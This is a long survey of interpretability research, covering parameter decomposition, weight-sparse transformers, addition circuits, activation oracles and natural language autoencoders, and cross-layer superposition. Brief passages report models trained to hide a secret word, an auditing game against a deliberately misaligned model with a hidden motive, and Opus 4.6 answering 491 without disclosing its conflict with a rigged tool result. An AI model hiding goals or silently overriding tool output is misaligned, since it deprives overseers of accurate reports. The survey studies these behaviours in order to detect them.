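Complete robustness may be an unrealistic goal. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted search over ablations could break even a good decomposition by removing only the circuits whose noise pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the search apply the same ablations to a whole batch of text. They think much greater robustness is achievable, but do not know how much is enough.

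### Whether grouping brings the problem back

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so it can account for only one step of a mechanism that spans layers. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the prompt is "The princess lost her crown", and the model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. One path carries the information that "princess" is female through two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP and two in the last layer's attention module. Each of the four has its own role, but describing any one of them doesn't explain the prediction.

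Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her". Six were enough when they deleted all the others, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could choose which of the deleted subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. They searched again with the adversary present and found a graph of 150 subcomponents, which they did not try to explain in full. Even then, the adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443. The six-subcomponent explanation is easy to read because it leaves out the subcomponents that suppress competing answers.

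To recover whole mechanisms, VPD has to group subcomponents. Its grouping method minimises

Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of tokens that need group i, k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α sets how much large groups cost. Merging two subcomponents means that there is only one group to list when a token needs both, but it adds an unnecessary part when a token needs just one. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents should merge if more than about 60% of the tokens that need one also need the other.

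These groups improve on supernodes, which an analyst assembles for a single prompt, because they follow a stated rule and apply to the whole dataset. But part of the original problem remains. The boundary of a mechanism depends on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. Their method also compares importances only on the same token, so it misses the link between the subcomponents that act on "princess" and the one that acts on "lost". The researchers rarely used the groups in their analyses because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

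It is also uncertain how best to measure whether subcomponents are related. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only this measure. Mayner had predicted that comparing the subcomponents' effects on the output would work best, but a measure based on which subcomponents are active together was better at recovering the known mechanisms of a small test network.

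Even perfect groups would not show how mechanisms affect one another. Parts needed on the same tokens may do unrelated jobs, and the grouping leaves out the nonlinear functions through which parts interact. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs measure how strongly one part influences another on a prompt but cannot be used to compute the model's output.

### Training models with few connections

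Another way to get simpler parts is to change how the model is trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

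They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it while holding every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The nodes were very small units, such as single neurons and attention channels. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar prediction loss. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired the model's performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

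One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. An MLP produces two signals at the opening mark, one that detects any quotation mark and one whose sign shows whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark a more likely output. The circuit works in several steps across layers, but each part has a simple role. Its main components have only 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that an analyst could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

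Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model failed this way, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence than reproducing known answers. However, the six channels in this simplified explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation omits another 59 neurons and channels with 1,217 connections.

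Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

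To study existing models, they instead trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. This sharply increased the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. An edit on a different task had a weaker effect.

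### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task: after a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", predict "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he". Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

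Other circuits did useful tasks, but not in the way the original model did them. In one, an attention head that originally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole phrase. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong on names. Some nodes also changed roles. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

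Drori also used prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Many of the circuits did this and failed on prompts where both people had the same gender, which the original model got right 81% of the time.

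These results do not directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori suggests that using averages might have given more faithful circuits of about 100 nodes, even for the pronoun task. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. In a reply to the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition described similar failures and recommended letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore. Nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold advantage holds under this test.

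In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test MLP weights one at a time, without pruning the model for a particular task. They remove a weight, have a language model write a rule for when it matters, and then restore it only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repairs no more than 25%. It must also meet this standard on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the weights sampled from the sparse models still have no short rule that passes. The test also doesn't show what a weight contributes when it matters.

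### Sparse connections between features

A third approach keeps CLT features but limits the connections between them. In an ordinary CLT, a feature can receive small contributions from thousands of earlier features, including through interference weights. A sparsely connected CLT learns a mask that turns off most of these connections. The remaining connections are the same for every prompt, so an analyst can read a circuit without first choosing a prompt.

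An early experiment on Pythia-70m, a six-layer open model, showed that this is possible. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections increased, and at a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable. But reconstruction was poor, many features never became active, and the method copied the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Feature splitting is a particular problem here. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each one.

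### The hope behind this work

These projects aim to explain how a network works in full, down to its smallest parts. Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, wrote in a short post that sparse models are appealing because their circuits apply across inputs instead of to one prompt, consist of individual neurons and attention channels, and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models could help researchers interpret frontier models even if nobody can afford to train a sparse model at that scale. Large and small models may learn many of the same circuits, so researchers could study a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They suspect that automated interpretability is held back by a lack of good units,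 which sparse circuits could supply. But they acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better units would not be enough.

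## The case that the explanation lies in combinations of units

CLTs, weight decomposition and sparse training are all attempts to find better units. Some researchers doubt that better units would be enough, because even a correct description of every unit could leave out how they combine. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", but almost none of the features that produce this answer represent it in full until the last few layers.

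### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is unusually easy to study because an analyst can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to final digits appears as a regular grid. The plot covers every one of these prompts, which leaves little room for dispute about what the feature responds to among them.

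On 36 + 59, the features form three paths:

- The final-digit path starts from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Together they activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for totals ending in 5.
- The medium-precision path starts from features for the numbers themselves and leads to a fairly narrow estimate of the total.
- The low-precision path starts from features for rough size, such as "about 30" and "about 59", and leads to a broader estimate of a total near 92.

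Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of these paths lookup table features. Each one links a property of the first number to a property of the second, like an entry in an addition table.

### Why no feature can detect a total in one step

The model needs this middle stage for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the result is above a threshold. If the inputs come separately from the two numbers, a and b, the result is

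p(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

where f(a) is the first number's contribution, g(b) is the second's and c is a constant. Suppose we want a feature that detects every total of 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the formula gives

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) + 2c = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

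A feature for one pair of digits avoids the problem. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature can collect all the pairs whose sums end in the same digit. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the model, where features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. No single unit computes the total from the two numbers, because this takes a set of pair features and another feature that combines their outputs.

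### How the imprecise signals meet at 95

Neither the size estimates nor the final digit alone is specific enough to give the answer, since several numbers are close to 92 and many end in 5. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5. If the size estimates limited the total to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate left. The model's signals are less clear-cut, as each raises the scores of many numbers, and 95 scores highest because all of them raise its score.

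To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the rest of the final-digit path but left the size estimates mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the size estimates but did not affect the final-digit path. The paths are therefore largely separate, which matches the attribution graph.

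The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had replaced the missing 6 with another 9. By the same logic, the model should answer 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The description "ends in 6" was accurate and correctly implied that the final digit would go wrong, but nobody could have predicted 98 from it alone, because the new answer depended on the strengths of all the remaining signals.

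### The "bag of heuristics"

The idea that models add in this way comes largely from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). They concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor from memory. They used activation patching to find which parts of four open models mattered. In Llama3-8B, the correct answer emerged in the MLPs in the second half of the model. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

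Most of these neurons follow simple rules. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Some neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, while others pass information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because many separate rules, in no particular order, combine to produce the answer.

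Some of the best evidence for the argument about combinations comes from Nikankin and colleagues' study of the model's mistakes. They expected the model to fail on sums that matched too few heuristics. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the sums that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. To tell whether the model will get a sum right, an analyst therefore needs to know not only which heuristics apply but also how strongly each one acts and how their effects add up.

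Later work found more structure than the word "bag" suggests. Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as a "graph of heuristics", because simple rules about the inputs feed into more complex rules about the output. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers instead of from features. They found a few dimensions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and keeping only these preserved much of the model's performance. They proposed a "Clock" algorithm that handles each remainder separately and combines the results at the end. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features mostly show high- and low-precision versions of this algorithm, although some important ones, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, don't fit.

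*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, where "ends with 91" features appeared on a problem whose answer was 491. The finding may not extend to every model. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

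### Whether this is per-unit analysis after all

Defenders of per-unit analysis can count the addition study by Ameisen and colleagues as a success. The researchers interpreted the units, mapped their connections and confirmed the main paths by intervening. The study looks like per-unit analysis plus a map of connections, since the researchers never proposed to stop at a list of units. The map also covers more than one prompt. When the researchers kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections between them made sense.

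This is good reason to think that combinations can be analysed. But on this account the connections are a large part of the explanation, and there are many more connections than units. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition, which form about 4.3 million possible pairs. Researchers could sort through them because addition has an exact definition and a limited number of cases. Most behaviours have neither, and even with addition the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on examples from ordinary text.

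As in the "Aunt Sally" example, the wiring diagram can miss a crucial step that depends on attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945". The diagram traced this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. An analyst could label every unit in the diagram correctly and still not know why the model chose 1945.

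### Top-down study and pragmatic goals

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recommend studying AI systems from the top down, starting with their overall behaviour and high-level representations. They argue that years of mechanistic work have given little insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed assumption at its foundation. One top-down method is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It compares a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, to find a direction that tracks a concept. The analyst can then monitor or change the model's activity along that direction without identifying the units behind it.

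Research on addition only partly supports the recommendation to study networks from the top down. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the overall representation of numbers and captured much of the behaviour with a few dimensions, which is the kind of compact account top-down study is meant to produce. But their account left out some features that matter to the result, and finding them required a more detailed analysis.

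Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more pragmatic position in December 2025. They recommend choosing a concrete safety problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using the simplest method that works. They treat a complete explanation as secondary. Barez and colleagues list this approach separately from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. A pragmatist can think that combinations of units are possible to analyse, but that a full analysis would take more effort than the problem at hand justifies.

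### Tools that describe a whole activation

Other researchers translate a whole activation into words instead of interpreting its units separately. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, which they called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They put placeholder tokens before a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and added an activation to each placeholder's vector in an early layer of the oracle, after rescaling the activation to that vector's length. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about the instructions the other model had received, and others asked for the words before or after the activation.

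Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These tests are useful because the secret isn't in the text. On ordinary text, an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding words and answer from those, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes using two models, one that turns the activation into text without seeing the question and one that answers from that text alone.

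A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question, which removes one source of plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average value of

‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain enough information to recover the activation. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always guesses the average activation. NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. A separate training run on a Qwen model, described in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 0.70.

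Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also ran several checks on the content:

- They paraphrased the descriptions. This lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.
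- They edited a description and used the resulting change in the activation to steer the model. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". Changing the description's rabbit references to mouse ones altered the rhyme as intended about half the time.
- They compared the descriptions with the original text. Many specific details were false, but general themes were more often right, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable.

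NLAs also helped in an auditing game reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. With an NLA, but without the data used to train in the motive, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

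### What a good description leaves out

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training criterion itself. Good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does, just as a catalogue number can identify a book without describing its contents. They accept that the steering experiments show a causal link between the activation and the output, but argue that the same results would fit several accounts of what the activation represents, such as a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

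Evidence from training supports their concern. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without written working. They checked whether the NLA's description mentioned a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer. Scores rose early in training but later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Training can apparently make a description better at identifying an activation but less informative about the reasoning.

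Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers, rather than the single layer the original NLAs read, along with a summary of earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, they rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Together, these changes improved results on most of their evaluations and made the verbaliser's claims about the text more accurate, but did not make it better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

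Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested that kind of knowledge more broadly. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake should help someone predict the effect of renaming them. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether many such edits would change a model's behaviour, first from the transcript alone and then with an interpretability tool.

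Activation oracles and NLAs did not improve the predictions, but neither did SAEs, so the result does not favour per-unit tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded methods that intervene on the model, such as activation patching, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment itself.

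Whole-activation tools avoid splitting the model into units, but they describe what the units jointly produced at one point, not how they produced it. This is a problem for anyone who believes that the explanation lies in combinations of units. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies to show that the mapping from activations to text has compositional structure, but that structure concerns what activations contain, not how the model computed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses. For 36 + 59, an ideal description might reveal that the total is near 92 and ends in 5, but it would not reveal the pair features or how their signals combine. NLAs also generate about 500 tokens for each activation,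 which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test with other methods. For the problem whose answer is 491, a user asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. The "ends with 91" features were already active while the model was processing the problem, and when it gave its final answer, it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's.

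## Is one feature computed across several layers, or computed once and carried forward?

Using per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The model may have computed the feature once and left it in the residual stream, strengthened it in later layers, or assembled it from parts in different layers. If one layer computed the feature, an analyst can explain it by studying that layer, and a dictionary that spans the layers mainly removes duplicates. If several layers each computed a part, studying any one of them can't fully explain the feature.

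### Four processes that look alike

Sometimes an earlier and a later layer both seem to be involved with a feature. The table lists four processes that could explain this and, for each, the result of a test. In the test, we hide the earlier layer's output from the later layer, leave everything else unchanged, and see what the later layer writes.

| Process | What the later layer writes | Result of the test |
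|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing that affects the feature | The feature keeps its full strength |
| Amplification | More of the same feature | The later layer's contribution shrinks or disappears |
| Cross-layer superposition | Another part of the same feature | The later layer's contribution stays the same |
| Multi-step circuit | A new feature, computed from the earlier one | The new feature weakens or disappears |

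Suppose a feature has a final strength of 1.0, with 0.6 written by layer 3 and 0.4 by layer 4. A dictionary would show the same gradual growth under amplification and cross-layer superposition. But if we hide layer 3's output from layer 4, the total should drop to 0.6 under pure amplification, because layer 4 would add nothing, and stay at 1.0 under cross-layer superposition.

A multi-step circuit is easier to recognise because the later feature means something different from its inputs. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that responds to words for uniqueness. Its strongest inputs are features for particular words, such as "special" and "exceptional".

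Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran this kind of test on whole layers. They subtracted one layer's output from a later layer's input, recomputed only the later layer, and measured how much its output changed. This detects direct connections but misses indirect ones, in which a layer in between uses the earlier output and passes on a result. To include indirect connections, they also skipped the earlier layer and let the change spread through the rest of the model.

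### A computation scattered over several layers

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, included cross-layer superposition in a list of project ideas. It wrote that this "Probably" happens, but asked for specific examples and a precise definition. We can build a clear example by hand, starting from a one-layer network in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024).

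The task is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, where each input is 0 or 1. The AND is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. The neuron adds up the inputs in its subset and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two of them are. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, we average all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 12:

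- If only inputs 1 and 2 are active, all 12 neurons output 1, and the average is 1.
- If only inputs 1 and 7 are active, the average should be 0. But if one of the 12 neurons is also connected to input 7, it outputs 1, and the average is 1/12, or about 0.08.

The error is small because few inputs are active at once and few of the 12 neurons share any other input. Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons can grow far more slowly than the number of pairs. If the m inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer needs a width of about √m times powers of log m. These results hold as m becomes very large and are a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that, in the simpler case where each input has its own dimension, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

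This computation can be spread over several layers by assigning each neuron at random to one of the MLPs in a deeper network with a residual stream. One part of the stream holds the inputs, and an orthogonal part holds the outputs. Every neuron reads only from the input part and writes only to the output part, so no MLP's output can affect what another MLP reads. The network then computes the same ANDs as if all its neurons were in one wide layer. It passes the test for cross-layer superposition because hiding one layer's output from another changes nothing.

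Each layer alone gives a noisier estimate than all the layers together. Suppose the 12 neurons for inputs 1 and 2 are spread evenly over four layers. When both inputs are active, each layer adds 0.25, so the reading reaches 1 after the fourth layer. When inputs 1 and 7 are active, the one misleading neuron is in a single layer. Averaging only that layer's three neurons gives 1/3 instead of 0, four times the error of the full average. If errors are independent, spreading the neurons evenly over L layers typically makes each layer's estimate about √L times as noisy as the full average.

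Partway through the network, the residual stream would therefore contain many partly computed ANDs, each weaker than its final value and with more error relative to its strength. An SAE trained there might learn features that make little sense, even though the full computation is simple.

### From possible to learned

Training may not find a solution that someone can build by hand. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) shows how much this can depend on the training objective. In its experiments, a one-layer network with 50 neurons has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained on higher powers of the error, from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100.

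The study measured this with the standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, this ratio is 1. The ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher powers. Shi and colleagues report that with the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This supports the idea that networks can learn to compute with shared neurons. But the network had only one layer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would spread the computation over several.

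Finding a readable feature is also weak evidence that a model learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that an analyst can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, provided the inputs are sparse. An analyst who can combine neurons from many layers has even more to work with, and could find a distributed feature that the model never uses. A convincing case would also have to show that later computation depends on the feature.

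### The missing limit on capacity

Existing theory mostly concerns what one layer can hold or compute. If only a few features are active at once, the width a layer needs to store features and read them back to a fixed accuracy can grow with the logarithm of the number of features stored. Computing new features takes more width, as *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows for several families of tasks, including lists of pairwise ANDs. If a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can be set up to perform any task in such a family, the number of outputs can grow at most in proportion to m²/log m, where m is the network's width.

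Shi and colleagues found no published capacity limit for features spread over several layers, and they point out that adding up the layers' widths would not provide one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so recording the stream after every layer gives 9,216 numbers for each token. Many of these numbers repeat the same information, because each layer adds to the stream it receives. An MLP takes only the current 768 numbers as input and has no direct access to neurons in earlier layers. A useful limit would need to specify which activations a decoder can use and account for how each layer depends on the ones before it.

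This gap matters less if one layer computes most of the features that seem to span layers, and later layers amplify them. In that case, as Shi and colleagues note, the limits for a single layer may already describe the relevant bottleneck.

### What multi-layer dictionaries find

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder provided the first suggestive evidence from a trained language model. Most of its features peaked at one layer, often fading gradually on either side, but many still had long output vectors in most or even all of the 18 layers.

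A long output direction at a given layer doesn't show that the layer computed the feature. This crosscoder rebuilds the residual stream, which contains everything earlier layers wrote, so a feature that one layer wrote still needs an output direction at later layers. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately, so a persistent feature of constant size would seem to fade if the rest of the stream grew. This could explain some of the decline after the peak. Gradual growth before the peak is more interesting, but amplification could explain it, and they say that circuit analysis would be needed to tell.

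The drift in the features' directions is similarly ambiguous. Some directions stayed fairly stable, while at least one feature persisted throughout the model as its direction changed rapidly. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. They found many features in both places, often pointing in quite different directions. The MLP seemed to pass these features on in a new direction without otherwise transforming them. This suggests that a direction can drift simply because a layer reads a finished feature and rewrites it in a new direction, without any joint computation across layers.

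Separate dictionaries for each layer suggest that some features are carried forward and others are computed in several steps. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared SAE features in adjacent layers. They found that many features pass from one layer to the next, while some behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier features and others become more specialised. These relationships are statistical, so they do not show which features caused which.

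Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested persistence more directly in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained one SAE on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Unlike a crosscoder feature, each feature in this SAE has the same direction at every layer, but its strength can vary from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

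This happened less often than Lawson and colleagues expected. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at only one. For example, a feature might be active at layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on another. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers, and found that the spread on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the spread across all tokens.

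The result counts against the idea that most features persist in a fixed direction. Lawson and colleagues see drifting representations as a major obstacle, but the overall pattern held when they corrected for some of the drift with a learned transformation for each layer. The design may also understate persistence, because their main SAEs kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer and token. A feature that remained in the stream could therefore disappear from the results if 32 others became stronger.

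Lawson and colleagues also explain why their method is not well suited to finding cross-layer superposition. Finding it would require joining the activations from all the layers into one vector, so that a single feature could have parts in several layers. They started with this approach but abandoned it, partly because it would have hidden how a feature's strength changes from layer to layer.

### Measuring how many layers a feature depends on

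Demou and colleagues take up this question with two measures of how widely a crosscoder feature spreads. They used eight consecutive layers from the middle of each model. Norm coherence takes the length of the feature's output direction at each layer and divides the sum of the lengths by the largest. Functional coherence does the same with the feature's dependence on each layer:

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / max(S₁, S₂, …, S₈)

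where Sₗ is the average proportional change in the feature's strength when the activation from layer l is set to zero at the crosscoder's input. Both measures run from 1, when everything comes from one layer, to 8, when all the layers count equally. If removing one layer changes a feature's strength by 80%, another by 40% and two others by 20% each, while the remaining four have no effect, its functional coherence is 1.6/0.8 = 2.

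For standard crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M, a small open model, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. A feature can therefore write to nearly every layer while its strength depends on very few. This weakens any argument that uses output directions to show that several layers compute a feature jointly.

Demou and colleagues then tried to train features that depend on more layers. Their fmxcoders differ from crosscoders in two ways. First, they build each feature's weights at every layer from a shared set of components, so the weights at different layers can't vary independently. Second, during training they leave each layer's activation out of the dictionary's input with a probability of 5%, but still train the dictionary to rebuild it. Neither change alone had much effect on functional coherence, but together they roughly doubled it to about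 4.

The features also seemed more meaningful. Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the tokens that activated each feature shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. A feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0. The table shows how many of the 16,384 features in each dictionary GPT-4o-mini placed clearly in either group.

| Model | Meaning: crosscoder | Meaning: masked fmxcoder | Surface: crosscoder | Surface: masked fmxcoder |
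|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The increase is large, but the comparison changes both the structure of the weights and the masking, so it doesn't show that spreading features over layers made them more meaningful. Another test suggests that much of the improvement comes from the structure of the weights. Demou and colleagues chose the single feature that best identified each class in six classification tasks and scored its accuracy from 0 to 100. On Gemma 2 2B, the fmxcoder scored 81.9 without masking and 73.0 with it, compared with 64.8 for single-layer SAEs and 51.2 for the standard crosscoder. Masking lowered the score on the other three models too. Each setting was also trained only once, and Demou and colleagues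 acknowledge that judges like GPT-4o-mini don't always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

### Why the dictionary cannot settle the question

Functional coherence measures what the crosscoder's dictionary depends on. Demou and colleagues calculated it by removing activations from the crosscoder's input after the model had produced them. This left the model's computation unchanged, so functional coherence does not measure what the model does.

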